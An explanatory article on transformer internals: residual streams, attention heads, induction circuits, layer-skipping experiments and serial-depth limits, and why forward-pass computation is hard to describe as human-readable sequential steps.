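# Distributed computation in transformers and why it resists step-by-step description

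## How a transformer turns text into a next word

A transformer is a type of neural network used in most current AI systems that write text. Given a text, a transformer language model computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. A program then picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Each run is called a forward pass. During a forward pass, many small components work in parallel and add their results to a shared set of numbers, so no single component produces the answer. People usually explain their own reasoning as a series of steps. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies which internal computations produce a model's behaviour, would often like to explain transformers the same way, but whether they can depends on how the model computes its output.

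GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, is weak by present standards but convenient to study. It has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Vig and Belinkov (2019) number the layers and heads from 0 to 11 in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*. Newer models seem to follow the same general plan, though the evidence is uneven. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the plan as documented for GPT-3 and Gemini and implied for Claude by Anthropic's research papers, but notes that OpenAI has not disclosed the architectures of GPT-4 and GPT-5. Many recent models also modify the parts. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) list variants of both attention and the MLP in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3.

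### From text to numbers

In *VISIT*, Katz and Belinkov (2023) ran the prompt "Buenos Aires is the capital of" through GPT-2 small, and the model continued it with "Argentina".

The tokeniser first splits the text into tokens, which can be whole words or parts of words. In *Transformer Explainer*, Cho, Kim and colleagues (2024) show "Data visualization empowers" split into "Data", "visualization", "em" and "powers". Spaces can also affect the split, so a name may be one token after a space but two at the start of a paragraph. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, including " Aires" with its leading space.

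Next the model looks up each token in a table and retrieves a list of numbers, the token's embedding. It adds a second list that encodes the token's position. The sum is the starting state of the residual stream at that position, the running total to which every later component adds. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) puts the stream's length at hundreds of numbers in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. The stream does no processing itself. It is the only channel through which components in different layers and at different positions affect one another, a point that *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a formal proposition.

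At first, the state at " of" holds information only about the word "of" and its place in the sentence. By the last layer it has to favour "Argentina", so information about the city must reach it from earlier positions. In a transformer, only the attention heads can move information between positions.

### Inside one layer

An attention head copies information from some positions to another. It has four parts, each a matrix of numbers that training has fixed:

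- The query part turns the state at the current position into a short list of numbers, often 64 or 128 of them, which serves as a search request.
- The key part turns the state at each available position into a list of the same length, which serves as a label to match against the request.
- The value part extracts from each available position the information that the head will carry if the match is good.
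- The output part converts what the head has gathered back to the full length of the residual stream, ready for adding.

The available positions are the current one and all earlier ones, because a mask blocks every later one. To compare a query *q* with the key *k* of some position, the head multiplies the two lists entry by entry, sums the products and divides by the square root of the lists' length *d*, which gives the score *q·k*/√*d*. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head multiplies each value by its weight, sums the results and passes the sum through its output part. Elhage and colleagues stress that choosing where to read (query and key) is separable from choosing what to move (value and output).

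In their example, Katz and Belinkov took states from the middle of the network and applied to them the step that normally turns only the last state into word probabilities. Read this way, the state at " of" gave "Argentina" a probability of less than 1% before block 8 (the ninth layer, as the count starts at 0) and about 63% after it. Head 11 contributed the most of the block's twelve heads. It put its greatest weight on " Aires", and the value it took from there corresponded most closely to the tokens "Aires", "Argentine", "Argent" and "Argentina".

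This evidence is limited because the 63% figure is for the whole block, including the MLP, and the analysis covers only one prompt. Katz and Belinkov also did not alter the head to see whether the answer changed. Their analysis doesn't show where the city became the country. Earlier layers may have added "Argentina" to the state at " Aires", or head 11's value and output parts may have made the conversion.

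The MLP, or multi-layer perceptron, comes after the heads and transforms the state at one position without access to the others. It consists of units called neurons, typically four times as many as there are numbers in the residual stream. Made of Bugs' *Transformers for software engineers*, a blog post that writes out the whole network as commented code, describes each neuron as multiplying the state by a fixed list of weights to get a single number, applying a nonlinear function to that number, and using the result to scale a second fixed list. The MLP's output is the sum of these scaled lists. According to Barez and colleagues, attention mostly moves information, while MLPs often transform it or retrieve facts.

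All of this enters the residual stream by addition. At every position, each layer applies the rule

**new state = old state + the sum of all head outputs + the MLP output**

or, in notation adapted from *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026), *h*(ℓ, *t*) = *h*(ℓ−1, *t*) + Σⱼ *a*(ℓ, *j*, *t*) + *m*(ℓ, *t*), where *h* is the state after layer ℓ at position *t*, *a* is the output of head *j*, and *m* is the output of the MLP. Software usually joins the heads' results end to end and multiplies them by one large matrix, which looks less like a sum. Elhage and colleagues show that the two calculations are algebraically identical.

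Applying the rule twelve times makes the last state at " of" a sum of 157 lists: the starting state, 144 head outputs and 12 MLP outputs. Components can't overwrite what earlier ones added, but they can cancel it by adding its negative. Because each component receives the sum so far, information can travel from input to output along far more routes than there are components.

The rule leaves out layer normalisation, in which GPT-2 rescales the state before it enters the heads or the MLP. The amount of rescaling depends on the whole state, so the effect of one contribution depends somewhat on the others. Barez and colleagues, like most of the field, approximate this step by folding it into the neighbouring matrices.

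After the last layer, the model compares the state with one fixed list of numbers for each vocabulary entry, which yields 50,257 scores, and softmax turns these into probabilities. The forward pass ends here. A separate step then chooses a token, and the choice depends on settings such as "temperature". In one display by Cho and colleagues, the most likely next token has a probability of about 73% at a low temperature and about 22% at a high one, although the network's scores are the same in both cases.

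### What runs in parallel and what runs in order

Attention heads work side by side, but some steps in a transformer still have to wait for others.

| Work | How it runs | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The heads of one layer | In parallel | They all start from the states that the previous layer left |
| The positions of a given text, within one layer | In parallel | The previous layer has already finished at every position |
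| The heads and then the MLP of one GPT-2 layer | In order | The MLP's input includes the heads' outputs |
| The layers | In order | Each starts from the state that the one before it produced |
| Newly generated tokens | In order | Each becomes part of the input to the next run |

The heads in a layer run "in parallel" in the sense that none uses another's output, whether or not the hardware computes them at the same time. The code in Made of Bugs computes the heads one at a time in a loop and gets the same result as a chip that computes them together. Changing the order of the twelve heads in a layer would not affect the result either, but changing the order of the layers would produce a different function.

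Because the model works on all positions in parallel, it computes a prediction after every token of the prompt, so the run that produces "Argentina" also produces a guess at what follows "is". Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, taught a workshop on these methods to thirteen philosophy graduate students and found that these extra predictions confused them. A chat window doesn't show these predictions, since it presents a reply as one finished block.

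Generation, by contrast, is serial. In the standard procedure, each run of the model produces one new token, and the program must choose that token before the next run can start. The mask saves some computation because it stops each position from using information from later positions, so earlier keys and values stay valid and software can store them for reuse. The model also generates its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before its answer, one token at a time.

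### What a step-by-step description requires

In one sense, a step-by-step description of a transformer is always available, because anyone with the weights can record every multiplication in a forward pass, in order. Made of Bugs compares this to reverse-engineering a large program without its source code, where one can trace the execution at every point and still lack the algorithms and names that a person needs to understand the program and predict its behaviour.

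A sequential, human-readable description is an ordered list of steps in which each step has content that people can name and causes the next. For the example prompt, a natural candidate is "the text mentions Buenos Aires; Buenos Aires is in Argentina; so the next word is 'Argentina'". This describes GPT-2 correctly only if one internal state represents the city, that state causes another that represents the country, and the second state causes the answer. If changing the network's state for the country left the answer the same, "Buenos Aires is in Argentina" would still be true, but it would not be part of the explanation.

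Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give a simple hypothetical mechanism that satisfies the definition. A model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", a neuron in the second layer responds to the combination by raising the score of "Prize", and nothing else in the model matters. Both steps are easy to name, and the second depends on the first. Heimersheim and Nanda add that a real circuit, the set of connected components that accounts for a behaviour, is typically much messier.

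Requiring content to be nameable is also a restriction. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information, and deliberately do not require it to have a natural human description. They also report that single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, so even a component that clearly matters may have no single name that fits.

### Testing causal links by ablation and patching

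To find out whether a component has a causal effect, researchers change it and see how the model's output changes. The simplest method is ablation, which replaces a component's output with zeros, or with its average over many texts, and lets the rest of the forward pass run. In the Nobel example, zeroing the head's output would leave no information about "Nobel" at the position of "Peace", so the neuron would lack half of what it responds to and the score of "Prize" would fall. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the average slightly more principled than zero, which has no special meaning inside a network.

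Ablation, which deletes a component's output, is imprecise because an internal state carries many kinds of information at once. For the prompt "The Colosseum is in", the states encode that the sentence is English, that it states a fact about a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Ablating a component deletes any information it carried about all three, so we cannot tell from a wrong answer which of them mattered.

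Patching is a more selective method, in which researchers replace an internal value with the value that the same part of the network had on a different input. Lincroft and colleagues illustrate it with three forward passes. In the first, the model completes a prompt about the Eiffel Tower with "Paris", and the researchers store its internal states. In the second, it completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". The third repeats the Colosseum prompt, but the researchers replace the state at one position in layer 20 with the stored state from the word "Tower". The model now answers "Paris", so replacing that one state was enough to change the answer in this context.

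Which components the experiment finds depends on the choice of the other input. Patching from "The Louvre is in" locates the components that handle the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence locates those that handle the language. The experiment doesn't detect components that work identically on both inputs, even if they contribute a lot to the answer.

The direction of the swap also matters. Suppose the second input in the Nobel example consists of random words. Copying a value from the random-word run into the normal run tests whether the normal value was necessary, and for both the head and the neuron it was. Copying a value from the normal run into the random-word run tests whether that value is sufficient. The neuron's value is enough to restore "Prize", but the head's value is not, because the word "Peace" is still missing. An experimenter who ran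 only this second test, one component at a time, would miss the head and report that the mechanism has one step instead of two.

Such tests can recover the whole computation when there are only two components and one route between them. GPT-2 small's answer about Buenos Aires comes from 144 heads and 12 MLPs that all add to the same sum. Reading head 11 identifies what one of them carries but doesn't test whether the answer depends on it. A step-by-step description requires a single order of steps, contents that people can name, and causal links from each step to the next. Which of these requirements does the computation in a real transformer fail to meet, and why?

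## How heads and layers combine their work

A description in ordered steps is accurate only if some parts of the network use what other parts have produced. Heads in the same layer can't use each other's output, but a head in a later layer can use what earlier heads added to the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues call this composition. They studied it in small attention-only transformers, which have no MLPs, because they had made much less progress in understanding MLPs.

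An earlier head can affect a later one in three ways:

- In Q-composition, the earlier output changes the later head's query, and so what it searches for.
- In K-composition, it changes the key at some position, and so which searches that position matches.
- In V-composition, it changes the value at some position, and so what the later head carries away from there.

Q- and K-composition change where the later head gets its information. V-composition leaves the attention weights unchanged and combines two movements of information into one. If one head copies information from position A to position B, and a later head copies it from B to C, together they move it from A to C. Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head. For instance, a head that attends to the subject of a clause and another that attends to the previous clause could combine to fetch the subject of the previous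 clause.

The lists that a head works with are typically between a tenth and a hundredth of the stream's length, so two heads can easily use different parts of the stream and have no effect on each other.

### The induction head, a circuit that reads as a sequence

An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies whatever followed it. Suppose the text is "Mr Potter sat down. Then Mr", with one token per word. In a two-layer model the circuit works like this:

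1. At the position of "Potter", a head in the first layer puts most of its weight on the position just before. It adds to the stream at "Potter" the information that the preceding token was "Mr".
2. In the second layer, the induction head computes a query from the final "Mr" that matches any position preceded by "Mr". The key at "Potter" now contains that information, so the head puts most of its weight there.
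3. The same head's value and output parts copy "Potter" to the final position, which raises its score as the next token.

The two heads connect through K-composition, because the key at "Potter" contains information about the token before it. If the current token has not occurred earlier, the induction head attends to the first token of the text and contributes almost nothing.

To test this account, Elhage and colleagues gave the model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, so knowing which words usually go together would not help. The induction heads still attended to the token that had followed the earlier copy of the current token. The weights also had the expected form, with query and key matrices that matched identical tokens and value and output matrices that copied them. In a later update to the article, Chris Olah reported that other researchers had reproduced the general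 results, and that Chan and colleagues had characterised induction heads using a stricter testing method.

This circuit nearly meets the requirements for a step-by-step description, because it has few parts, each carries information we can name, and the second head depends on the first. But the first published account was too simple. Elhage and colleagues found a bug in the software that produced their diagram of which heads compose, and the corrected diagram showed that two of the induction heads also use a head that attends to the last several tokens. The three steps above describe the minimal version, without this additional head.

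### From 144 heads to 23 trillion paths

The same analysis applies to a larger attention-only model, and the number of possible sequences can be counted exactly. Once the attention weights are fixed, a head only multiplies its input by fixed matrices. For one head *a* in the first layer and one head *b* in the second, the whole model is a product that anyone can multiply out:

**(1 + *b*)(1 + *a*) = 1 + *a* + *b* + *ba***

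Each "1" in the brackets stands for the input that a layer passes on unchanged. Each term on the right is a path from input to output. The "1" there skips both layers, *a* and *b* each go through a single head, and *ba* goes through both, which makes it a virtual attention head. Elhage and colleagues call this procedure path expansion. With *H* heads in each of *L* layers, a path can go through one head or none at each layer, so there are (1 + *H*)^*L* paths.

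Two layers of 12 heads give 169 paths. GPT-2 small has 12 of these layers, so its heads alone give 13¹², or about 23 trillion, paths. Reading them all at one path per second would take more than 700,000 years. More than three quarters of the paths go through 11 or 12 heads. Exactly 144 go through one head, and 9,504 go through two.

These figures don't show how much each path contributes, and a few short ones could account for most of the output. Elhage and colleagues measured this in a two-layer model by running it repeatedly with stored values, which let them remove all paths above a chosen length. Paths through two heads had little effect on the model's accuracy, though they expected such paths to matter more in larger models. They tested all these paths together because many contributions that are negligible individually could still matter in total. For the same reason, a reader of a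 short list of important paths needs to know that the omitted paths have little combined effect.

### What the expansion leaves out

The expansion is not exact for GPT-2 because the model also has MLPs, and a neuron's response to a sum is not the sum of its responses to the parts. Suppose a simplified neuron outputs zero until its input exceeds 1, then outputs the excess. If two heads each contribute 0.7, neither produces any output alone, but together they produce 0.4, which can't be assigned to either head's path. GPT-2's neurons respond more smoothly, but the difficulty is the same. According to Elhage and colleagues, MLPs make up two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

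Attention weights cause another problem because they depend on the text. To hold them fixed, researchers record them during one run and reuse them. Setting layer normalisation aside, the expansion of an attention-only model then reproduces the model's output for that prompt. It may fail for any other prompt, and it doesn't explain why the weights took the values they did.

In the induction head example, the expansion leaves out the first step of the circuit. The path that raises the score of "Potter" runs from that word's embedding through the induction head to the output. The previous-token head is not on this path because it contributes to the attention weights, which the expansion treats as fixed.

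Restoring that step requires expanding the attention scores too. With 12 heads per layer, each second-layer query is a sum of 13 contributions, and so is each key. Every score is therefore a sum of 169 products. Softmax then makes each attention weight depend on all the scores.

### Why one attention pattern can mislead

One shortcut is to infer what a head does from where it attends. Wen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, examined this shortcut on Dyck languages, which consist of correctly nested brackets, so "[()]" is valid and "([)]" is not. A programmer would track the nesting with a stack, adding each opening bracket to a pile and removing it when its partner arrives, so that the last unmatched bracket is always on top. One would therefore expect a head to attend to the last unmatched bracket, and earlier researchers had reported such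 patterns.

Wen and colleagues proved that a good model doesn't need one. They considered two-layer transformers whose first layer supplies only the type and nesting depth of each bracket. Under minor conditions, a model of this kind can predict perfectly at every length only if it satisfies what they call the balance condition:

**(*k*_open − *k*_close) · (*q*₁ − *q*₂) = 0**

Here *k*_open and *k*_close are the keys of a matching pair, and *q*₁ and *q*₂ are the queries of any two closing brackets. The condition requires the difference between the pair's attention scores to be the same whichever closing bracket is at the current position. The pair's contributions can then cancel, as they should, because a completed pair does not affect what comes next.

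Many attention patterns satisfy this condition, including one that gives every position equal weight. With equal weights, each closing bracket cancels its opening bracket's contribution to the total, so only the brackets that are still open affect the result. The MLP can then compute which of them came last. Because the attention pattern is the same for every string, inspecting it tells us nothing about nesting, although the model handles nesting perfectly.

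Wen and colleagues saw similar behavior in two-layer transformers trained in the usual way. The models reached at least 97% accuracy, but their attention patterns typically did not resemble a stack. Training also produced very different solutions, even when the researchers severely restricted the architecture.

The models were small and the language artificial, so the result doesn't show how often attention patterns are misleading in GPT-2. Wen and colleagues also say that it doesn't contradict work that traces a whole circuit. It applies to conclusions drawn from one part in isolation. For example, someone who looked only at the previous-token head in the induction circuit would correctly conclude that it copies the preceding word, but wouldn't learn what the copy is for.

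### Whether layers act as stages

Whole layers might be better steps in a description than heads or paths, since there are few of them and they run in a fixed order. If layer 10 depends on the finished result of layer 9, deleting layer 9 or swapping the two should ruin the output.

The first evidence against this came from image recognition. In 2016 Veit and colleagues studied residual networks, whose layers add to a running total much as transformer layers do. According to *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), these networks tolerated the deletion of layers, whereas comparable networks without the running total did not. Veit and colleagues concluded that a residual network behaves like an ensemble of shallow networks, in which many short paths contribute to the result and none is essential. The 2023 paper repeated the deletion test on a transformer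 and found that only the first layer was crucial. Removing any other single layer made the predictions almost imperceptibly worse.

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models with 12 to 48 layers. They report that the models kept 72–95% of their original prediction accuracy without retraining, although changes to the first layer were catastrophic. In the middle layers, swapping did less harm than deleting.

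Lad and colleagues propose four broad stages. The model first joins tokens into words and names, then builds up features of the context, then turns these into candidate next tokens, and finally removes candidates that no longer fit. They say the boundaries are fuzzy and several stages can run at once. The stages summarise what a range of layers mostly does, which is a much weaker claim than saying that each step causes the next. If a model still works after a layer is deleted, that doesn't prove the layer was idle, because other components may compensate for its loss.

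Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, made larger changes to the 32-layer Llama2-7B and the 24-layer BERT-Large. They left the first and last layers in place and altered a growing block in the middle:

| Change to the middle layers | Effect on benchmark scores |
|---|---|
| Skip them | Gradual decline |
| Run them in reverse or random order | Gradual decline, smaller than from skipping |
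| Run them all on the same input and average the results | Gradual decline for most tasks, steep for maths word problems |
| Replace them all with copies of the central layer | The worst of all, with a rapid fall to the level of guessing |

The copies failed, which shows that the middle layers do different things, but shuffling the layers had only a mild effect, so much of their work doesn't depend on a particular order. *Deja Vu* (2023), a paper on making models run faster, had already reported that running pairs of layers in parallel preserved accuracy on a series of tasks. Sun and colleagues found that maths was the main exception, and they take this to suggest that some order-dependent reasoning happens within a single forward pass.

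### How much of its depth a model uses

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) tested how far layers build on one another's results. They skipped one layer at a time in Llama 3.1 70B and measured how much the contribution of every later layer changed. Skipping a layer in the first half changed later contributions considerably, while skipping one in the second half changed them little but affected the final prediction about as much as skipping an earlier layer did. Csordás and colleagues infer that the later layers are important to the current prediction but work largely independently of one another. Skipping second-half layers only at earlier token positions had almost no effect on predictions at later positions.

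They also found no sign that harder problems use more layers, either in questions that chain several facts or in maths problems of increasing difficulty. The samples were small, with 10 maths problems for most of the layer-skipping tests and 20 examples per difficulty level. In a further test, they trained linear maps to predict the internal states of Qwen 2.5 14B from those of the much shallower 1.5B model. The best matches were between layers at the same relative depth, as if the larger model spread similar work over more layers.

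Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, extended this work to Qwen2.5 models of four sizes. They define effective depth as the point where a model moves from building features to refining its prediction, and they locate it in three ways. The first finds the layer where contributions, on average, stop cancelling what is in the stream and start reinforcing it. The other two apply the model's final output step to intermediate states, as Katz and Belinkov did, and find where the resulting prediction comes close to the final one. One of these compares the whole distribution, and the other compares the five most likely tokens. The table gives effective depth as a share of all layers, first for an everyday common-sense task (HellaSwag) and then for competition maths (AIME24).

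| Qwen2.5 Instruct model | Layers | Reinforcement begins | Distribution close to final | Top five tokens overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28 | 0.61 / 0.71 | 0.79 / 0.86 | 0.86 / 0.86 |
| 7B | 28 | 0.64 / 0.68 | 0.93 / 0.93 | 0.96 / 0.96 |
| 14B | 48 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.85 / 0.90 | 0.96 / 0.96 |
| 32B | 64 | 0.69 / 0.69 | 0.95 / 0.92 | 0.97 / 0.95 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that the share is roughly constant across sizes and difficulty levels, and that models trained to write long chains of thought don't use more of their depth per token. However, the location of the transition depends on the measure, and by the first measure, three of the four models in the table use somewhat more depth on the harder task. Hu and colleagues call their metrics somewhat unstable, and by the second measure, one model's value drops to 0.07 on a set of school maths problems. *A Closer Look into LLMs for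 Table Understanding* (2026) applied the top-five measure to questions about tables and found similar shares in mixture-of-experts models, which activate only some of their MLPs for each token.

Averaging may explain why depth helps even when the layers barely build on one another. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, measured how far each layer of Pythia-410M turns the residual stream. For 99.6% of tokens, the middle layers made small changes of similar size. They then fitted a formula to the prediction error of about 200 models and found that the part due to limited depth shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/depth, with an estimated exponent of 1.2 ± 0.3. Layers that made similar estimates with different errors would produce this pattern, because the errors would partly cancel in the sum. Averaging would also fit Sun and colleagues'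 result, since copies of a single layer would repeat the same errors. But smooth, gradual refinement can produce a similar curve, and Liu and colleagues relied partly on simplified networks without attention to distinguish the two explanations.

A low effective-depth score can also result from the way layers add to the stream. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, use the term for a different quantity, which measures how similar the stream's states are across layers. It equals 1 if all the states are alike and the number of layers, *L*, if they are unrelated. Models with at least 7 billion parameters and 32 to 64 layers scored between 1.15 and 2.30. Low scores are expected because each state contains everything added before it, which makes neighbouring states similar. Even if the layers' additions were all unrelated, the score would be 2*L*/(*L* +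 1), which is always below 2. Fifteen of the 16 models tested scored below that value, largely because their layers' additions resemble one another. Gahtan and colleagues reject the conclusion that the layers go unused. Their argument doesn't affect the layer-skipping results, which come from interventions rather than measurements of similarity.

*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) gives the best evidence that depth does follow a chain of reasoning. The models read short family stories and had to combine between 2 and 10 relationships to name how two people are related. The answer was a single token, so the relevant work happened in one forward pass, whereas Csordás and colleagues had averaged over all the tokens of longer answers. In some of the larger models, including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, correct answers became readable several layers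 earlier for easier stories than for harder ones. Patching showed that with longer chains, models generally started combining information across positions earlier and spent more layers on it. Curth and colleagues call this evidence limited for pretrained models. It was clearer in GPT-2 and Pythia models they trained specifically on the stories, and strongest when that training did not preserve the models' general language ability.

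## Serial steps in human reasoning and in a forward pass

Deliberate human reasoning is largely serial, but it is only a small part of what a brain does, and much of the rest happens in parallel.

### One decision at a time in a parallel brain

Psychologists have measured the serial part with dual-task experiments. A participant presses a key to show whether a tone is high or low, and names a letter that appears a fraction of a second later. Both tasks are easy, but as the gap between tone and letter shrinks, the reaction time to the letter grows by almost the same amount. Pashler (1994), in *Dual-Task Interference in Simple Tasks*, attributes this delay to a central bottleneck. People can perceive the letter while they deal with the tone, and can make two movements at once, but they choose only one response at a time.

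Psychologists disagree about how strict the bottleneck is. *A Computational Theory of Executive Cognitive Processes and Multiple-Task Performance* (Meyer and Kieras, 1997) argues that participants often queue the tasks because the instructions give one of them priority. In *Virtually Perfect Time Sharing in Dual-Task Performance* (Schumacher et al., 2001), people who practised two tasks with equal priority then did both together with almost no slowing. Defenders of the bottleneck reply that practice may shorten the time each choice takes so much that the two choices rarely overlap. *A Central Capacity Sharing Model of Dual-Task Performance* (Tombu and Jolicœur, 2003) shows that sharing a limited capacity between the tasks predicts much of the same data as a strict queue.

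*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2025) estimates that people think and act at about 10 bits per second. A typist at 120 words a minute produces about 10 characters a second, and each character carries only about one bit because English is so predictable. The senses take in roughly a billion bits per second. *The Brain Works at More Than 10 Bits per Second* (Sauerbrei and Pruszynski, 2025) objects that the estimate leaves out the fast, mostly unconscious control of the body. This objection is compatible with a slow deliberate process running alongside faster ones, and global workspace theory is one account of how the two connect.

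Smolensky (1988) drew a similar contrast in *On the Proper Treatment of Connectionism*, a paper about the neural networks of the time. A novice following written instructions consciously applies one rule after another. An expert who sees the answer at once relies on what Smolensky called the intuitive processor, in which many simple units affect one another in parallel. On his account, a list of rules can describe the novice's procedure exactly but the intuitive processor only approximately. A forward pass resembles the intuitive processor in this respect, but its layers run in order, and the number of layers limits how many serial steps it can take.

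### Why a fixed number of layers limits serial depth

The serial depth of a computation is the length of its longest chain of operations in which each must wait for the one before. Someone who adds up eight numbers one at a time does seven additions in a row. Four people could add the numbers in pairs, then add the pair sums in pairs, and finish in three rounds. Both methods use seven additions, but the first has a serial depth of seven and the second has a depth of three.

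*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) counts depth in this way for Google's Gemma 3 models, with each operation taking at most two numbers. It gives upper bounds of 4,490 for one forward pass of the 1B model and 11,662 for the 27B model, both at maximum text length. These are upper bounds because another arrangement of the same computation might be shallower.

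Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for a standard transformer:

**depth ≈ *L* × (4 log₂ *d* + log₂ *S* + 17)**

Here *L* is the number of layers, *d* the length of the residual stream and *S* the number of tokens, with the logarithms rounded up. For GPT-2 small, with 12 layers, a stream of 768 numbers and a text of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives a depth of about 800. Doubling the length of the text adds 12 to the depth, one for each layer, but it also adds a lot of parallel work.

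Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved a general limit of this kind using threshold circuits, which are networks of simple gates that each check whether enough of their inputs are 1. They showed that a threshold circuit of constant depth can simulate any transformer with a fixed number of layers, so a longer input makes the computation wider but not deeper. Such a transformer therefore can't do some tasks that need more consecutive steps as the input grows, such as solving systems of linear equations.

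The theorem assumes that the precision of the model's numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length, and that the memory its MLPs need is at most proportional to that precision. The result about linear equations also requires that some problems solvable in a reasonable (polynomial) time can't be solved with very little (logarithmic) memory, which most complexity theorists believe but nobody has proved. The theorem concerns one fixed model on inputs of unlimited length, so it doesn't establish whether a particular 80-layer model can solve a particular set of five equations.

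The order of the layers also restricts where a result can be used. An attention head in layer 5 can't read a result computed in layer 20 at an earlier position. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) illustrates this with a story in which a man takes his fishing pole and drives to "the bank". It cites experiments by Lepori and colleagues on Gemma 2 9B, in which the state at such an ambiguous word represented a single meaning only in deeper layers. The shallow layers at later words could use only the ambiguous version, which led to errors.

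The same restriction applies whenever a model tracks a changing situation. Mozer and colleagues write each update as *s*ₜ = *f*(*s*ₜ₋₁, *x*ₜ), where the new state depends on the old one and the latest input. If a model performs the updates one by one, each new state must lie in a deeper layer than the last, so the number of layers limits the number of updates. A recurrent network avoids this limit because it carries its state forward from one input to the next at the same layer. A transformer has to combine the updates in a way that needs fewer consecutive steps, if one exists.

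### Solving long chains in few layers

One way to find out which tasks allow this is to compare a transformer with a group of computers. In the massively parallel computation model, many machines each hold a small part of the input. In every round, each machine performs any computation on the data it holds, and then all the machines exchange messages at once, which is the role attention plays in a transformer. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, proved that a transformer with *R* + 1 layers can carry out any deterministic procedure that takes *R* rounds. Conversely, the machines can simulate a transformer with *L* layers in a number of rounds proportional to *L*.

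For this correspondence, Sanford and colleagues allow the calculation at a single position to be any function, whereas a real MLP is far more limited. They also assume that precision grows with the logarithm of the input length, and that the machines' memory and the model's width grow more slowly than the input. The transformer that simulates the machines needs a residual stream much larger than one machine's memory, so matching their number of rounds doesn't mean matching their use of resources.

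Their main example extends the induction heads of the previous section. For the text "baebcabebdea", an ordinary induction head predicts "b", the letter after the last earlier "a". In the two-hop version, the model continues from that "b", finds the "b" before it and predicts the letter that follows, which is "c". For *k* hops, the model can double the number of hops covered in each round instead of doing *k* lookups in a row. Once it has found where one hop leads from every position, it can look up the result stored at each destination to find where two hops lead. The next two rounds extend this to four hops and then eight. Sanford and colleagues proved that ⌊log₂ *k*⌋ + 2 layers with one head each are enough, so six layers are enough for 16 hops.

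They then trained small transformers of two to six layers on strings of 100 letters. Six layers were enough for up to 16 hops, five for up to 8 and four for up to 4, as the formula predicts. The attention patterns also closely matched useful intermediate results, such as the position reached after a certain number of hops. The claim that logarithmic depth is necessary, as well as sufficient, depends on an unproved conjecture about how many rounds parallel machines need to tell one large cycle from two smaller ones.

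In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) obtained a more general result for finite-state automata. An automaton is a device with a finite set of states that reads symbols one at a time and changes state according to a rule. A turnstile, for example, unlocks when it receives a coin and locks again after a push. Liu and colleagues proved that a transformer can exactly reproduce an automaton's behavior over *T* symbols with far fewer than *T* layers. They call such solutions shortcuts, and found that ordinary training produced them for a wide variety of automata.

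The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist for inputs of a given length, but not that training will find them or that they will work on other inputs. The trained shortcuts were brittle. Even an exact shortcut is hard to describe as a sequence of steps, because it computes the automaton's answer without going through the states in order.

### The parity of 10110100

The parity of a string of bits is 0 if it has an even number of 1s and 1 if it has an odd number. A person would probably read the string from left to right and change a running parity at every 1:

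| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Running parity | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each entry in the bottom row depends on the one to its left. A transformer could instead combine the bits in pairs, with one round per layer:

| Round | Parities that the model computes |
|---|---|
| 1 | Bits 1–2: 1; bits 3–4: 0; bits 5–6: 1; bits 7–8: 0 |
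| 2 | Bits 1–4: 1; bits 5–8: 1 |
| 3 | Bits 1–8: 0 |

Both methods give 0, since the string has four 1s. But the pairwise tree never computes the parity after bits 3, 5, 6 or 7. Someone who explained the tree as a running total would report four internal states that do not exist, although each reported value would be true of the string. The explanation would also omit states that the tree does use, such as the parity of bits 5–6, even though changing that state would change the answer.

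The tree is one possible algorithm, but nothing above shows that any real model uses it. A model could also count the ones. An attention head that gives all eight positions equal weight would compute the average of the bits, 0.5. An MLP with access to the length could then recover the number of ones, four, and check whether it is even, without computing the parity of any smaller part of the string.

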